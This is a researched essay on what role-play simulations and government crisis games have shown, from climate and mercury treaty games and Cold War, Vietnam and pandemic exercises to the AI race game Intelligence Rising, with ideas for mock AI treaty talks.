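The 2018 evaluation covered 39 sessions in eight countries, with 2,042 participants aged 11 to over 75. Players answered questionnaires shortly before and shortly after their session. Every measure in the table runs from 0 to 1, and the first two rows show the proportion of people who answered correctly. The effect size is the average gain divided by the spread of people's answers. Rooney-Varga and colleagues treat 0.3 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

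| Measure | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that people are causing climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Understands how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Knows the effects of climate change | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Feels urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Feels hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intends to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

These gains are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. The most impressive is probably the gain on accumulation, which even people with a lot of scientific training often misunderstand, although half the players still got it wrong afterwards.

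People who started out unconcerned changed much more. Urgency scores rose from 0.59 to 0.69 among the third of players who began with the least sense of urgency, an effect size of 0.86, but fell slightly among the most concerned third. Some of this difference would probably have appeared without any game, because people who give unusually low or high answers once tend to give more ordinary ones the next time. The evaluation had no control group to show how much of the change came from this tendency.

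The study also had no control group, so it is hard to know which part of the session worked. Besides playing a role, players heard a talk, read a memo and saw alarming maps, and a good lecture might have taught them as much about accumulation. Rooney-Varga and colleagues say a comparison with ordinary teaching is still needed, and they accept that the first questionnaire may have primed people for the second. Some of the researchers had helped to build C-ROADS, and members of the project team ran 29 of the 39 sessions.

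Players whose sense of urgency rose most also reported the largest rises in their intention to act. Gains in hope had a weaker link to intention, and gains in knowledge had none. If feelings drive intentions, a ministry can't expect a factual briefing to make its officials want a treaty. But the link may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires, since someone who has just ticked "alarmed" may feel obliged to say they will act.

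About 44 per cent of participants had to play the climate game as part of an unrelated course, and they gained about as much as those who had chosen the session or a course on the subject. This removes most of the concern that the game attracted people who already agreed with its message. There is more doubt about response bias, because only 42 per cent of participants supplied a usable pair of questionnaires, and those who completed both were keener to act from the start. Leaving out the sessions with the lowest response rates made little difference to the links the researchers found between gains.

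Some political opponents of climate policy also changed their minds. Among US players who opposed government regulation of the free market, the proportion who accepted that people cause climate change rose from 65 to 82 per cent. Among those who favoured regulation, it rose from 86 to 91 per cent. Rooney-Varga and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the two groups after play. However, because they ran 104 tests, they counted a result as significant only if p was below 0.00048. This is a sensible guard against false discoveries, but it makes it very easy to conclude that a gap has closed. The gap had narrowed from 21 points to nine, but the remaining difference would be significant by the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.018).

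A later survey of 2,080 US players broadly supports these findings (Rooney-Varga, Hensel and colleagues, 2021, *Building Consensus for Ambitious Climate Action through the World Climate Simulation*). It found larger gains among people who value individual freedom, competition and clear hierarchies than among those who value equality and interdependence. People in the first group started lower, so they had more room to gain. They also moved towards the second group's values. Such a deep change after a single session needs to be checked months later.

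### When the science is in dispute

World Climate begins after the main scientific argument is over, but many treaty talks begin while governments still disagree about whether there is a problem that needs a treaty. In *The mercury game*, Stokes and Selin (2014) describe an exercise they wrote about this earlier stage. It is set during the UN discussions on mercury between 2003 and 2009, before governments concluded the Minamata Convention in 2013.

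The game has eleven roles and lasts three hours. Eight players speak for governments or groups of governments, and the other three for a campaign group, a coal industry association and an Arctic scientific body. Each player reads confidential instructions and a shared 20-page scientific assessment, which has gaps and uncertain estimates. The industry's scientist casts doubt on the assessment, the campaigner wants sweeping action at once, and the Arctic body supplies information without taking a position, so the government players have to decide whom to believe.

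Players have to decide how much evidence is enough. Small-scale gold miners, for example, use mercury to extract gold and then burn the mercury off. Players can conclude that there is enough evidence to include this mining in future negotiations, or that there is too little and it needs more study. A government that dislikes the cost of a treaty can therefore dispute the evidence without mentioning the cost.

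Stokes and Selin surveyed 151 science students and 34 social science students in nine North American university classes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the science students' rating of their own knowledge of mercury policy rose from 1.87 to 3.65, and the social science students' rating rose from 2.35 to 3.79. The researchers also asked factual questions, which are less affected by students overrating themselves. Science students gave twice as many correct answers as before about how people become exposed to mercury, and social science students gave 50 per cent more.

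The social science students also came to see scientific uncertainty as a more important obstacle to environmental treaties, as the science students had from the start. One complained that the science "got lost in the negotiations" because it had no formal place in them. The science students still struggled afterwards to describe what developing countries wanted. This study had no control group either, and only 34 participants, but it is plausible that each group learned something about the other's subject without catching up on it.

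The later history of the real estimates shows why this is worth teaching. In 2008 the UN estimated that small-scale gold mining emitted between 250 and 500 tonnes of mercury a year. By 2013 the estimate was over 700 tonnes, probably because the first figure was too low and not because emissions had grown. Mining was now the largest source, so negotiators who had been thinking mainly about coal plants also had to think about poor miners scattered across many countries, for whom conventional pollution controls were little use.

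### Residents and officials in the same room

Rumore, Schenk and Susskind (2016), in *Role-play Simulations for Climate Change Adaptation Education and Engagement*, describe a project whose players, unlike most students in a mock treaty, had to live with one another's decisions. The New England Climate Adaptation Project wrote a separate game for each of four coastal communities, using local climate projections and interviews about local politics. Players in Wells, Maine, had to plan for an invented beach town that storms kept hitting. Between 110 and 170 people took part in each community, and the project deliberately mixed residents with local officials.

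Questionnaires from 510 participants showed increases in concern about local risks, in the belief that the town should act, and in confidence that it could. All three increases were statistically significant, but with that many people even a small average change can reach significance. People who had arrived very confident became slightly less so, because the game showed them how difficult adaptation would be. This drop may be as useful for training leaders as the general rise in confidence. It also suggests that players were not just becoming more positive about everything.

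Researchers interviewed 140 participants four to six weeks after the exercise, and more than half showed clear signs of greater empathy for other viewpoints. After the exercise, 72 per cent of participants supported a consensus-building approach like the one they had just practised. They had all seen it work in a game where nobody's home or elected office was at risk, so support might be lower when the stakes are real.

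Rumore and colleagues also ran a different game with 76 transport planners, decision-makers and others in Rotterdam, Singapore and Boston, who had to decide whether to change plans for a new highway because of uncertain climate risks. Afterwards, the players rated uncertainty as a bigger complication than before and thought it more important to involve other organisations, but they disagreed about which ones. Players in Boston praised the role of non-governmental groups, while many in Singapore were wary of much outside involvement. The game left local ideas about government largely in place.

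Nienke Maas, a Dutch participant, noticed that the planners handled uncertainty inconsistently, Augusta Free Press reports. When traffic forecasts were doubtful, they planned for the heaviest load, but their attitude to climate forecasts was "we do not know so we do not take this into account". A lecture could also point out this inconsistency, but planners probably wouldn't display it there.

Some evidence also points to better plans. Cranston, Rhode Island, was updating its natural hazards plan when its residents played, and *Role-Playing Game Effective for Climate Change Planning* (2016) credits the role-plays with many of the ideas in the updated plan. All four communities began using the project's climate projections in their planning. Rumore and colleagues attribute these changes to the whole two-year project, not just the games, because it also gave the towns data and partners they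 had lacked.

### Model UN and model G20

Far more young people probably encounter diplomacy through Model United Nations, in which students represent member states at a mock conference. Research on it is thin despite its popularity. Kensicki, Harlow and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Impacts of Educational Simulations*, note that many findings on the skills such simulations build are anecdotal, and that several studies rely on facilitators' observations or students' written self-reports. Teachers also complain that experienced delegates get by on knowing the game's procedure instead of studying the real UN.

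Kensicki and colleagues studied two model G20 summits, each a week long, for students in Boston and Cambridge, England, most of them of high school age. The 88 students who completed both surveys rated their public speaking higher at the end (3.74 out of 5, up from 3.23), as well as their communication across cultures (4.05, up from 3.70). Their teamwork rating fell from 4.06 to 3.86, which may be chance. The paper's abstract lists greater self-efficacy among the benefits, but its results section describes the survey evidence for this as inconclusive. Many of the students came from elite private schools and were already very confident. These figures are all self-ratings, which may be unreliable, since the executives in a negotiation seminar overrated their own progress.

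### Does the effect last?

Most of these figures come from people who had just spent hours cooperating with others, when goodwill is likely to be highest. The New England interviews give some evidence that the changes last, but they cover only the first few weeks.

The longest follow-up is of the Climate Action Simulation, a sister game to World Climate that models energy as well as climate. In *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action*, Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025) report from data on 1,246 participants that gains in knowledge and engagement lasted six months and led to real-world action. This is the best available evidence against the claim that the effect wears off. The evidence on action is weaker because, according to Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025), participants themselves attributed their actions to the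 game, and some might have acted anyway. Climate Interactive develops these games, and its executive director is one of the paper's authors.

In *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, an educational programme increased people's involvement in collective climate action, but the increase had disappeared by three months. The paper recommends practical support afterwards, such as links to organisations that are already active. The two results are compatible, since people can stay worried about a problem without finding a way to act on it. Diplomats may be especially likely to end up in this position, because their ministries give them instructions, and a game won't change those instructions unless the people who write them have played too.

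### What could carry over to talks on AI

The rounds of World Climate would transfer easily to AI governance. Delegations could pledge limits on the computing power that companies in their countries may use to train advanced AI. A facilitator could then add up the pledges, show how much computing power remained outside any limit, and send everyone back to bargain. This needs only arithmetic, and it would teach players that pledges can add up to too little even when each one requires a sacrifice from a government. Stokes and Selin advise casting people against their own views, such as an environmentalist as the coal lobbyist, and this would work just as well with an AI safety campaigner as a chip exporter. The New England practice of seating officials with the people their decisions affect would work too.

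Mock AI talks have no equivalent of the temperature that players see at the end of each round in climate games, because governments have no agreed model that turns a limit on training into a probability of disaster. A designer could invent one, and players who watched the danger fall with each pledge might well leave alarmed and eager to act. But they would have learned the designer's opinions, which they may trust more because a computer calculated the results.

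As a partial remedy, the facilitator could build on the adjustable assumptions in C-ROADS by running the same pledges through two rival models, one in which dangerous abilities require enormous computing power and one in which better software soon makes them achievable with much less. A treaty that limits only computing power might succeed in the first model but fail in the second, so the delegations would have to look for terms that work tolerably well in both. Nobody knows whether this would create the sense of urgency that a single number seems to.

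For now, the Mercury Game is a better template for AI. Negotiators preparing for the Manchester Compact could all read the same assessment of AI risks, including its gaps, and hear about it from a company scientist, a campaigner and a neutral expert. They would then have to say how much evidence is enough to justify binding rules. Between rounds, the facilitator could revise a central estimate, as the UN did with gold mining, to test whether the draft treaty still works. In the debrief, the facilitator could draw on Maas's observation to ask the negotiators whether, without an agreed forecast, they had planned for the worst case or for nothing at all.

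## Did crisis games change what leaders did?

During the Cold War, the US government ran crisis games for officials who could act on what they learned, sometimes within weeks. They are the best place to look for evidence that games improve plans and decisions. Classroom studies can hardly measure this, and few people who negotiate a mock climate treaty will ever negotiate a real one. The evidence from the crisis games consists of memos, final reports and players' memories, and some of the most repeated stories are based only on memory.

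### Two Cold War games at RAND

In the mid-1950s, two divisions of RAND each designed a political game, and both called it the Cold War Game. John Emery (2021) reconstructs the games from RAND's archive in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*. The mathematicians wanted rules that would fix the consequences of every move. Players could see one another's boards, and a table set out in advance the effects of a hydrogen bomb attack. In a first attack, the target could lose half its capital and 30 per cent of its population. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union opened by bombing each other, and the third player, an invented Middle East, then occupied them both.

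Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier and two colleagues in the social science division thought this design ridiculous and built a game with very few fixed rules. Specialists played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. A player wrote down a move, dated it and gave it to a referee, who judged whether that government could do it, though the player could argue back. The player also chose who would hear about the move, but the referee could leak it, or a false version of it, to the other side. A separate group played "Nature" and supplied events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of important people. The referee could also return to an earlier move and play it forward differently. RAND's later Day After exercises also move their players back in time.

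The division played the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The last run lasted a month and took up nearly all the working time of 13 people, including three senior diplomats from the State Department. In one episode, the Soviet team kept modernising its forces and pressed its case by economic, cultural and political means, but avoided dramatic aggression. This divided NATO, because member governments would not spend heavily until they were convinced the alliance's weapons and tactics would make sense in the future. The American players found their French allies maddening. These arguments led to an analysis of the terms on which Washington might share nuclear weapons with Europe. The organisers considered it one of the game's most useful products.

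Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, assessed the method as a way to educate players, try out strategies in advance, and find problems worth researching. The designers had reason to doubt the second use, which was the most ambitious. In his original proposal, which Emery quotes, Goldhamer did not envisage a game that could test strategies effectively and quickly. Their colleague Joseph Goldsen pointed out that apparent defeats in world politics sometimes turn out to be beneficial, so it is hard to say at the end of a game who did well. Goldhamer and Speier were more confident that players gained insight into the pressure and moral difficulty of making foreign policy, though they attributed this partly to how seriously their players took their roles.

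Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the social scientists' game. Emery attributes this to the game's realism, which made players feel responsible for what they did, while the mathematicians' players were moving percentages around. But the games differed in almost everything else too. For example, players in one game were told the exact consequences of a nuclear attack, and a referee in the other could reject moves as infeasible. A few runs with different players can't show which difference explains the result, and Emery accepts that it is uncertain why the mathematicians' players were so quick to attack.

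W. P. Davison, another RAND social scientist, observed that people who called for "bold, imaginative policies" in the classroom became as cautious in the game as the leaders they had criticised. He thought they also judged real decisions differently afterwards. Such a change in attitude is valuable, but it does not show whether any of them gave a president different advice.

### Berlin, 1961

The RAND game spread to the State Department and to universities, including MIT, where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield ran his own version. The economist Thomas Schelling helped develop a faster format, which the government soon had a use for in the Berlin crisis. Nine days after East Germany began to seal off West Berlin, Paul Nitze's *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation* (1961) invited senior officials to spend a long weekend playing out what might follow. Nitze, an assistant secretary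 of defense, feared that news of the game would do serious damage, so he gave it the cover name "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning".

The plan was to start from a scenario in which a military step was imminent or under way. Two teams of four would write strategies for the American and Soviet governments at the same time. Each strategy had to include the moves the team expected from its opponent and its response to each. The control team would combine the strategies, work out what would result, add events elsewhere in the world and give each team a separate intelligence report as the starting point for the next session. After four sessions, the teams would exchange all their papers so that each could check what the other had meant by its moves.

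According to Nitze's paper, the game would explore what each side could do and give players practice at conveying intentions through actions and at reading the enemy's. Nobody expected it to predict outcomes or test policies, because it contained "too many arbitrary elements".

The archive entry for *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* confirms that officials from the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department played four moves between 8 and 11 September. A second game followed at Camp David at the end of the month. Nitze's list of proposed participants includes McGeorge Bundy, Dean Acheson and Henry Kissinger, but it doesn't prove who came. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming research at the Hoover Institution, names Kissinger as a player. By her account, a domestic episode quickly became a nuclear showdown and led to some conventional fighting, but play ended close to the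 status quo and both sides thought they had won.

Schneider also says that the players applied the game's lessons directly in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and talked about how influential the game had been. She may well be right, but her account cites no document from the time. The same officials had lived through the rest of the real Berlin crisis, including the stand-off between American and Soviet tanks at Checkpoint Charlie in October 1961, which could have taught them similar lessons. Gould (2003), in *Living in the Question?*, a collection of later discussions about Berlin, quotes researchers who warn that faulty memories have sent scholars on "wild goose chases". Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings during the missile crisis, and a recording of an adviser citing the game would be much better evidence than a tribute years later.

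A participant in several crisis games of this period told WGBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, about one in which Americans, British, French and Germans tried out a new allied procedure. The allies had divided a crisis into three stages and decided in advance what to do in each. After two and a half days, everyone agreed that the procedure had only changed the argument from what to do next to which stage they had reached. Governments that set thresholds for emergency action on AI could run into the same problem, and they could find out by playing a similar game over a weekend.

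### Why players rarely used nuclear weapons

The same participant had expected the games to escalate easily. The organisers set up an early one to study decisions at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, because they assumed that a war would quickly involve the headquarters. But even after many games, little had ever happened there. The control team fed both sides false information to provoke them, which rarely worked. The participant thought that senior officials were too cautious to act recklessly even in play, and that they assumed the Soviets were equally cautious. Americans usually played the Soviets too, so the games seldom tested that assumption.

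Reid Pauly, a political scientist, examined the records of 26 political-military games played between 1958 and 1972. Emery reports that players used nuclear weapons in only two. They held back even when the opponent had no nuclear weapons and when using their own would have brought a tactical advantage. Pauly found that three kinds of reasoning best fit their reluctance: fear of retaliation, doubt that nuclear weapons were practical, and worry about what allies, the public and colleagues would think of them. Players rarely called the weapons immoral. The diplomats, officers and strategists in these games were more reluctant to use them than players from outside the elite.

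When players did use nuclear weapons in the MIT games, US troops were facing serious defeat, and the players regretted it afterwards. Emery suspects that moral feeling also influenced players in the other games, but that they kept it private because their profession treated such talk as unserious. We can't tell from the records, which contain only the reasons players gave in front of colleagues. It is also uncertain whether a real president would be as reluctant as the players were.

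### SIGMA and the war in Vietnam

The SIGMA games are much better documented, and the record is discouraging. The Pentagon ran ten of them between 1962 and 1967 on the growing conflict in Southeast Asia, according to Jacob Ganz in the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a panel discussion with historians of the Vietnam War. Players included McGeorge Bundy, by then national security adviser to two presidents; CIA director John McCone; General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and General Curtis LeMay, who led the Air Force.

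The two most important games took place in April and September 1964, while President Johnson was running for election and deciding how far to go into Vietnam. The April game had three teams of about 15, according to the archive entry for the *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. One represented the United States and South Vietnam, another represented North Vietnam and the Viet Cong guerrillas, and the third represented China. The teams described their military and political moves in written messages, and a control team of experts decided the results.

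The American side repeatedly tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up. In the September game, the bombing had begun by April 1965 on the game's calendar, and Viet Cong activity immediately increased. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) finds the same pattern throughout the series, despite changes in players, scenarios and rules. As early as 1962, the communist team said its aim was "to win even though it might take years", while the Americans seemed to want only to avoid losing.

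By 1985 the games had a reputation for predicting events, as the title of Kempster (1985), *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, suggests. Marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February 1965 in the game and on 8 March in reality, and the games also predicted more than 500,000 American troops and large protests at home. But the games deserve more credit for their broad warning about a long war than for their dates, because a control team has to put every event on some date and people remember the predictions that come true. In the April game, Ho Chi Minh also flew to New York in peasant dress and charmed the delegates in fluent English, which never happened.

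Even the broad warning depended on the control team's judgement. Nobody in the Pentagon knew how much bombing North Vietnam could stand, so the team had to decide, and LeMay and others complained that it had given air power too little weight. In the Hoover Institution discussion, the historian Mark Moyar makes the related objection that the games mostly examined gradual bombing, whereas the Joint Chiefs wanted to hit North Vietnam hard from the start. If so, a general could accept every result and still believe that his own plan would have worked. The war proved the sceptics of gradual pressure right, but in 1964 the games' critics had reasonable grounds for questioning the method.

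Some players did change their minds, or at least grew more doubtful. Schneider and Ganz found that McCone and George Ball, the under secretary of state, both recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. Later in 1964 Ball asked the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, "Why are we contemplating an air action against the North" when a recent war game had shown that it would not work. This is much stronger evidence than anything known about the Berlin game, because Ball wrote it while the decision was still open and used the game to support his argument.

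The results made little difference. Bundy thought they were too pessimistic, and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, thought the games put human emotion ahead of rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to the president.

Schneider suggests that the games may have helped delay the argument. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and also a senior official, later described the planning of spring 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed Johnson to act before the election. Bundy was talking about the planning as a whole. Schneider's extension of the idea to SIGMA is a hypothesis, though it would explain why the Pentagon kept playing games whose results its leaders disliked.

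The following summer's game came too late to influence Johnson's decision to send more troops. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* dates the game to 26–30 July 1965 and describes its players as mid-ranking officers and officials. Johnson had held his main meetings on the war the week before, and he announced the decision on 28 July, while the game was still going on. The organisers had planned a discussion of several hours for senior leaders, who cut it to 30 minutes. The game's director complained about this in three paragraphs of his report.

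Moyar doubts that Johnson needed the warning. He thinks the president expected a long and bloody war but believed leaving would be worse, because other countries in the region would fall to communism. A game about how to fight in Vietnam didn't address that fear. To influence Johnson, the Pentagon would have needed a second game in which the United States withdrew, so that he could compare the two.

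### Proud Prophet, 1983

Schelling wanted the most senior leaders to play themselves, and two decades after Berlin they did. Frank Jones describes how this happened in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, published by the US Army War College. In November 1981 Schelling proposed a superpower crisis game to Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, and General David Jones, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They wanted to test the war plans under the stress of a crisis. The game, Proud Prophet, began in June 1983. Several hundred people took part, and play ran around the clock for twelve days spread over seven weeks. Weinberger and the new chairman, General John Vessey, made the final American decisions through stand-ins, so most players didn't know the two men were involved. Schelling ran the control team.

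The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, and NATO took four days to work out who was responsible. When Soviet-led forces began to break through in Germany, Weinberger ordered a limited strike with low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded in kind. The two sides explained their actions to each other over a hotline, but neither believed the other, and each strike led to a larger one. Weinberger eventually followed NATO's doctrine to its last stage, a general nuclear response, and the simulated war killed half a billion people.

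The American team had a different task from the earlier players, so its result does not necessarily contradict Pauly's finding. Earlier players could invent a strategy and usually invented one that stopped short of nuclear war, while Weinberger's team was testing plans that already contained a series of nuclear steps. Proud Prophet is therefore better evidence of where those plans could lead if leaders carried them out than of what leaders would choose.

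Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, writes that Weinberger and Vessey found many strategic concepts irresponsible or beyond what American forces could do, and rejected them immediately. These included using nuclear weapons early and launching missiles on warning of an attack. He says they also learned that the Soviets would not accept a ceasefire after a limited strike. However, Americans played the Soviets, using US experts' understanding of Soviet war plans, so the game could show that limited strikes might fail to stop a war, but not that Moscow would really have fought on.

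If Bracken is right, this is the clearest case of a crisis game changing policy. But his account is a recollection by someone closely involved, as is that of Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger. War Room relies mostly on these two accounts and a newspaper article by William Langewiesche. The Pentagon has released the official report with its findings and their "real world implications" blacked out. The text that is still readable includes the observation that signals one side thinks are clear can baffle the other. NATO's formal doctrine, which the American team had followed to catastrophe in the game, stayed in force until 1991. Weinberger may have changed what he would have done in a crisis without changing the alliance's official plan, but only documents that are still secret could show whether he did.

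### Crimson Contagion, 2019

In a more recent case, officials wrote down the lessons of an exercise and broadly agreed with them. Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise involving federal agencies, a dozen states and many hospitals. Most participants played their real-life roles. In the scenario, travellers brought a new strain of influenza from China to Chicago, and the planners forecast 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

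The department's draft report from October 2019, which The New York Times revealed the following March, described a government that was short of money and unsure who was in charge. States and hospitals struggled to find out what equipment was available, the country could not make enough of its own protective gear, and cities decided separately whether to close schools. After Covid-19 reached the United States in January 2020, officials ran into many of the same problems.

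Three months is too short to build mask factories, so the department can't fairly be blamed for every shortage. Deciding which agency leads takes much less time, yet confusion over who was in charge also returned. The White House later pointed out that it had responded to the exercise with an order to improve flu vaccines. The order was a sensible response to the disease in the scenario, but it did very little against a coronavirus. It would have been better to settle who was in charge first, because that confusion would have mattered in any epidemic.

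### From a player's lesson to a decision

Players mostly thought they had learned something. Barringer and Whaley (1965), in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, contacted all 148 senior participants in Bloomfield's games, and 82 replied. Nearly 70 per cent reported learning from the experience, and about 65 per cent described their involvement as intense or extreme. Of 25 people interviewed in person, 19 could recall at least the crisis and the purpose of their game, in some cases after six years. Ten had given more thought to the policy problems it raised. The survey came from the centre that ran the games, but its main conclusion was modest: games mostly "sensitize" people, making them more aware of things they already knew.

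George Ball fits this description well. He was already sceptical of the war, and SIGMA gave him a vivid example to use against people who disagreed. McGeorge Bundy took part in the same series and dismissed it. Getting powerful people to play therefore doesn't guarantee that they will believe the result, though it worked for Proud Prophet if Bracken's memory is accurate. Weinberger could also reject a bad idea on his own authority, whereas Ball had to persuade Rusk, McNamara and finally Johnson.

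Recent games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan suggest that secrecy doesn't fully explain why leaders fail to act on crisis games, although a few people around Johnson could keep SIGMA from him. Members of Congress have played one of the Taiwan games, and newspapers and television have reported the results of others, so the White House almost certainly knew about them. The results indicated that a war would be costly and would drain American stocks of munitions. Yet Schneider and Ganz reported in September 2024 that the United States had not increased those stocks and that Taiwan had not significantly changed its defense plans. Leaders who knew about the results still had to find the money and overrule officials with other priorities.

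Organisers of a game for ministers could at least make its influence easier to trace by asking each minister and adviser, before play, what they would do about the real decision ahead and who would have to approve it. The players would write down their answers then and again after the game. A year later, an official would compare both sets of answers with what the government had done. Nobody appears to have done this for Berlin or Proud Prophet, so the evidence of their influence depends heavily on what a few players remember.

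## What happens when players race to build advanced AI?

Intelligence Rising is the best-documented game about advanced AI. Its players run governments and technology companies that compete to build advanced AI, and its designers have published the main rules and an account of 43 games. Like much of the evidence on Cold War crisis games, the account depends heavily on memory, in this case that of three people who both designed and ran the game.

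### From free play to fixed rules

The game began in July 2017, when Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI. It "did not end well", according to CSER's project page, *Intelligence Rising*. Avin and others spent the next two years trying out free-form versions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants.

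In the free-form games, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and the facilitator decided what happened. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. When the game ended in 2035, unemployment was 17.1 per cent, but services such as a universal basic income kept the public fairly content. China was about to found a small city on Mars. The press reported that somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

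Free play explores many scenarios, but groups face such different situations that their actions are hard to compare. So the designers met in Oxford in September 2019 and wrote a tabletop version with fixed teams and a fixed path of research. They began testing an online version in April 2020, during the pandemic, and resumed in-person games in 2022. A British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over the game later that year.

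### The teams and their goals

The fullest description of the rules is in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2025 paper in *Futures*. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies, one American (Alphabet or Microsoft) and one Chinese (Tencent or Baidu). Most teams have two or three people. Unlike in some other games, nobody plays the AI systems.

Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power (the ability to attack and defend computer systems) and budget. It also has a supply of AI "talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, a team takes two policy actions of its own invention and assigns its talent to research or products. It can keep its research and one of the two actions secret.

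Research follows a "technology tree" with two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for AI that learns by acting in increasingly complex environments. Each lane has several levels, and success at one level opens the next and unlocks cards that a team can develop. An early language model, for example, unlocks a text-writing product, which adds a point to the budget, and automated propaganda, which adds a point of soft power. Some applications bring "concerns", harms that can reduce a shared score called global stability unless a team spends an action on them.

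Radically transformative AI, the most advanced level of the game's tree, transforms society as a whole. It comes in two forms. One is AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a large set of specialised systems that together can do as much as AGI without a single agent in charge.

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the briefing slides for players of Intelligence Rising, lists two ways to win. A team wins if one of its four scores is 3 points above the next highest and stays there for a full turn, or if it safely develops artificial general intelligence or comprehensive AI services. Everyone loses if global stability reaches 0, or if anyone develops either technology without enough safety work. The slides describe no way for all four teams to win together.

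### One turn

The turn below is invented, but it follows the published rules. Global stability stands at 5, and the teams have finished negotiating.

| Team | Public action | Secret action | AI talent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Proposes common safety standards | Offers Alphabet money to build autonomous weapons | Safety research |
| Chinese government | Pays for scholarships in AI | Tries to steal Alphabet's research | Safety research |
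| Alphabet | Opens a laboratory in Europe | Accepts the US government's offer | A more advanced language model |
| Tencent | Recruits through its video games | Strengthens its cyber defences | A product that automates office work |

Once all four teams have committed to these choices, the facilitator resolves them with six-sided dice, counting each 5 or 6 as a success. If one success is enough, a team succeeds a third of the time with one die, 56 per cent of the time with two, and 70 per cent with three.

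Alphabet has put three units of talent into its language model, so it rolls three dice and gets a 2, a 3 and a 6. The model works, and everyone hears about it. China also rolls three dice, in private, and gets a 5, which gives it a copy of Alphabet's research without Alphabet knowing. Tencent's product sells well but puts many office workers out of a job. Nobody has spent an action on helping them, so the facilitator lowers global stability to 4. The facilitator then describes the public events as if they were news and starts the next turn.

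The US team now believes its side is ahead, but it no longer is. The team could respond to the unemployment, push its safety standards or find out whether Alphabet's computers are secure, but it has only two actions. The designers set this limit to make attention scarce. A game has four to six rounds of about half an hour each, so the team will have few chances to correct a mistake.

### A treaty, and who keeps it

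Suppose the US team is alarmed by the new model and proposes a treaty that bans research on the next level of AI until the four teams have completed an agreed list of safety projects. After a hard negotiation, everyone signs.

Most negotiation exercises would stop there and add up the scores, but in Intelligence Rising the facilitator can then run an optional defection check. The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply with the treaty or try to cheat. Each party also learns how easy cheating would be, which depends on how much effort the teams put into verification.

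The published account gives no odds of cheating successfully, so the numbers here are invented. If the treaty contains only promises, the facilitator might rule that cheating succeeds on any roll except a 1, an 83 per cent chance. If the governments have used several actions to inspect data centres and track chips, the facilitator might demand a 6, and the chance falls to 17 per cent. A government that uses its actions on inspections cannot also use them to deal with unemployment or build up its defences. But inspections also reassure honest parties, some of whom might otherwise cheat only because they expect others to.

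Players agreed to slow down or to build the technology jointly in only a few of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when they did, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually defected. The players may have been more reliable than this suggests. If each of four signatories is 80 per cent likely to comply, and they decide independently, there is only a 41 per cent chance that all of them will. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, each signatory would have to be more than 97 per cent likely to comply. One defection by a leading developer may be enough to ruin an AI treaty, so negotiators need a much better compliance regime than they would for a treaty that still works when a few parties cheat.

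This makes the defection check one of the most useful parts of the game for training negotiators. World Climate has no such check, but organisers of mock treaty talks could easily add one. They could run it once, tell the delegations how many had cheated but not which ones, and give them half an hour to rewrite the inspection clauses before running it again.

### Who played, and who remembered

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and added up to almost 200 hours of play. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk or work on it, and these had 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people. Their hosts were:

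- think tanks and other non-governmental organisations (7 games)
- university courses (7)
- student groups (6)
- training courses outside universities (6)
- AI companies (4)
- academic groups (3)
- insurance companies (2)
- others (3)

Of the 43 games, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States, eight entirely online and none in China. In at least 10 games, most of the players already worked on developing or governing AI, and in another 15, most were training to do so. At least 39 of the games included somebody with expert knowledge. The list has no category for governments, although the charity says government AI policy teams are among its clients.

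These players knew much more about AI than most ministers do, and many were already worried about it, so it is not surprising that at least one team championed AI safety in almost every game. Any risks they took with safety are more surprising.

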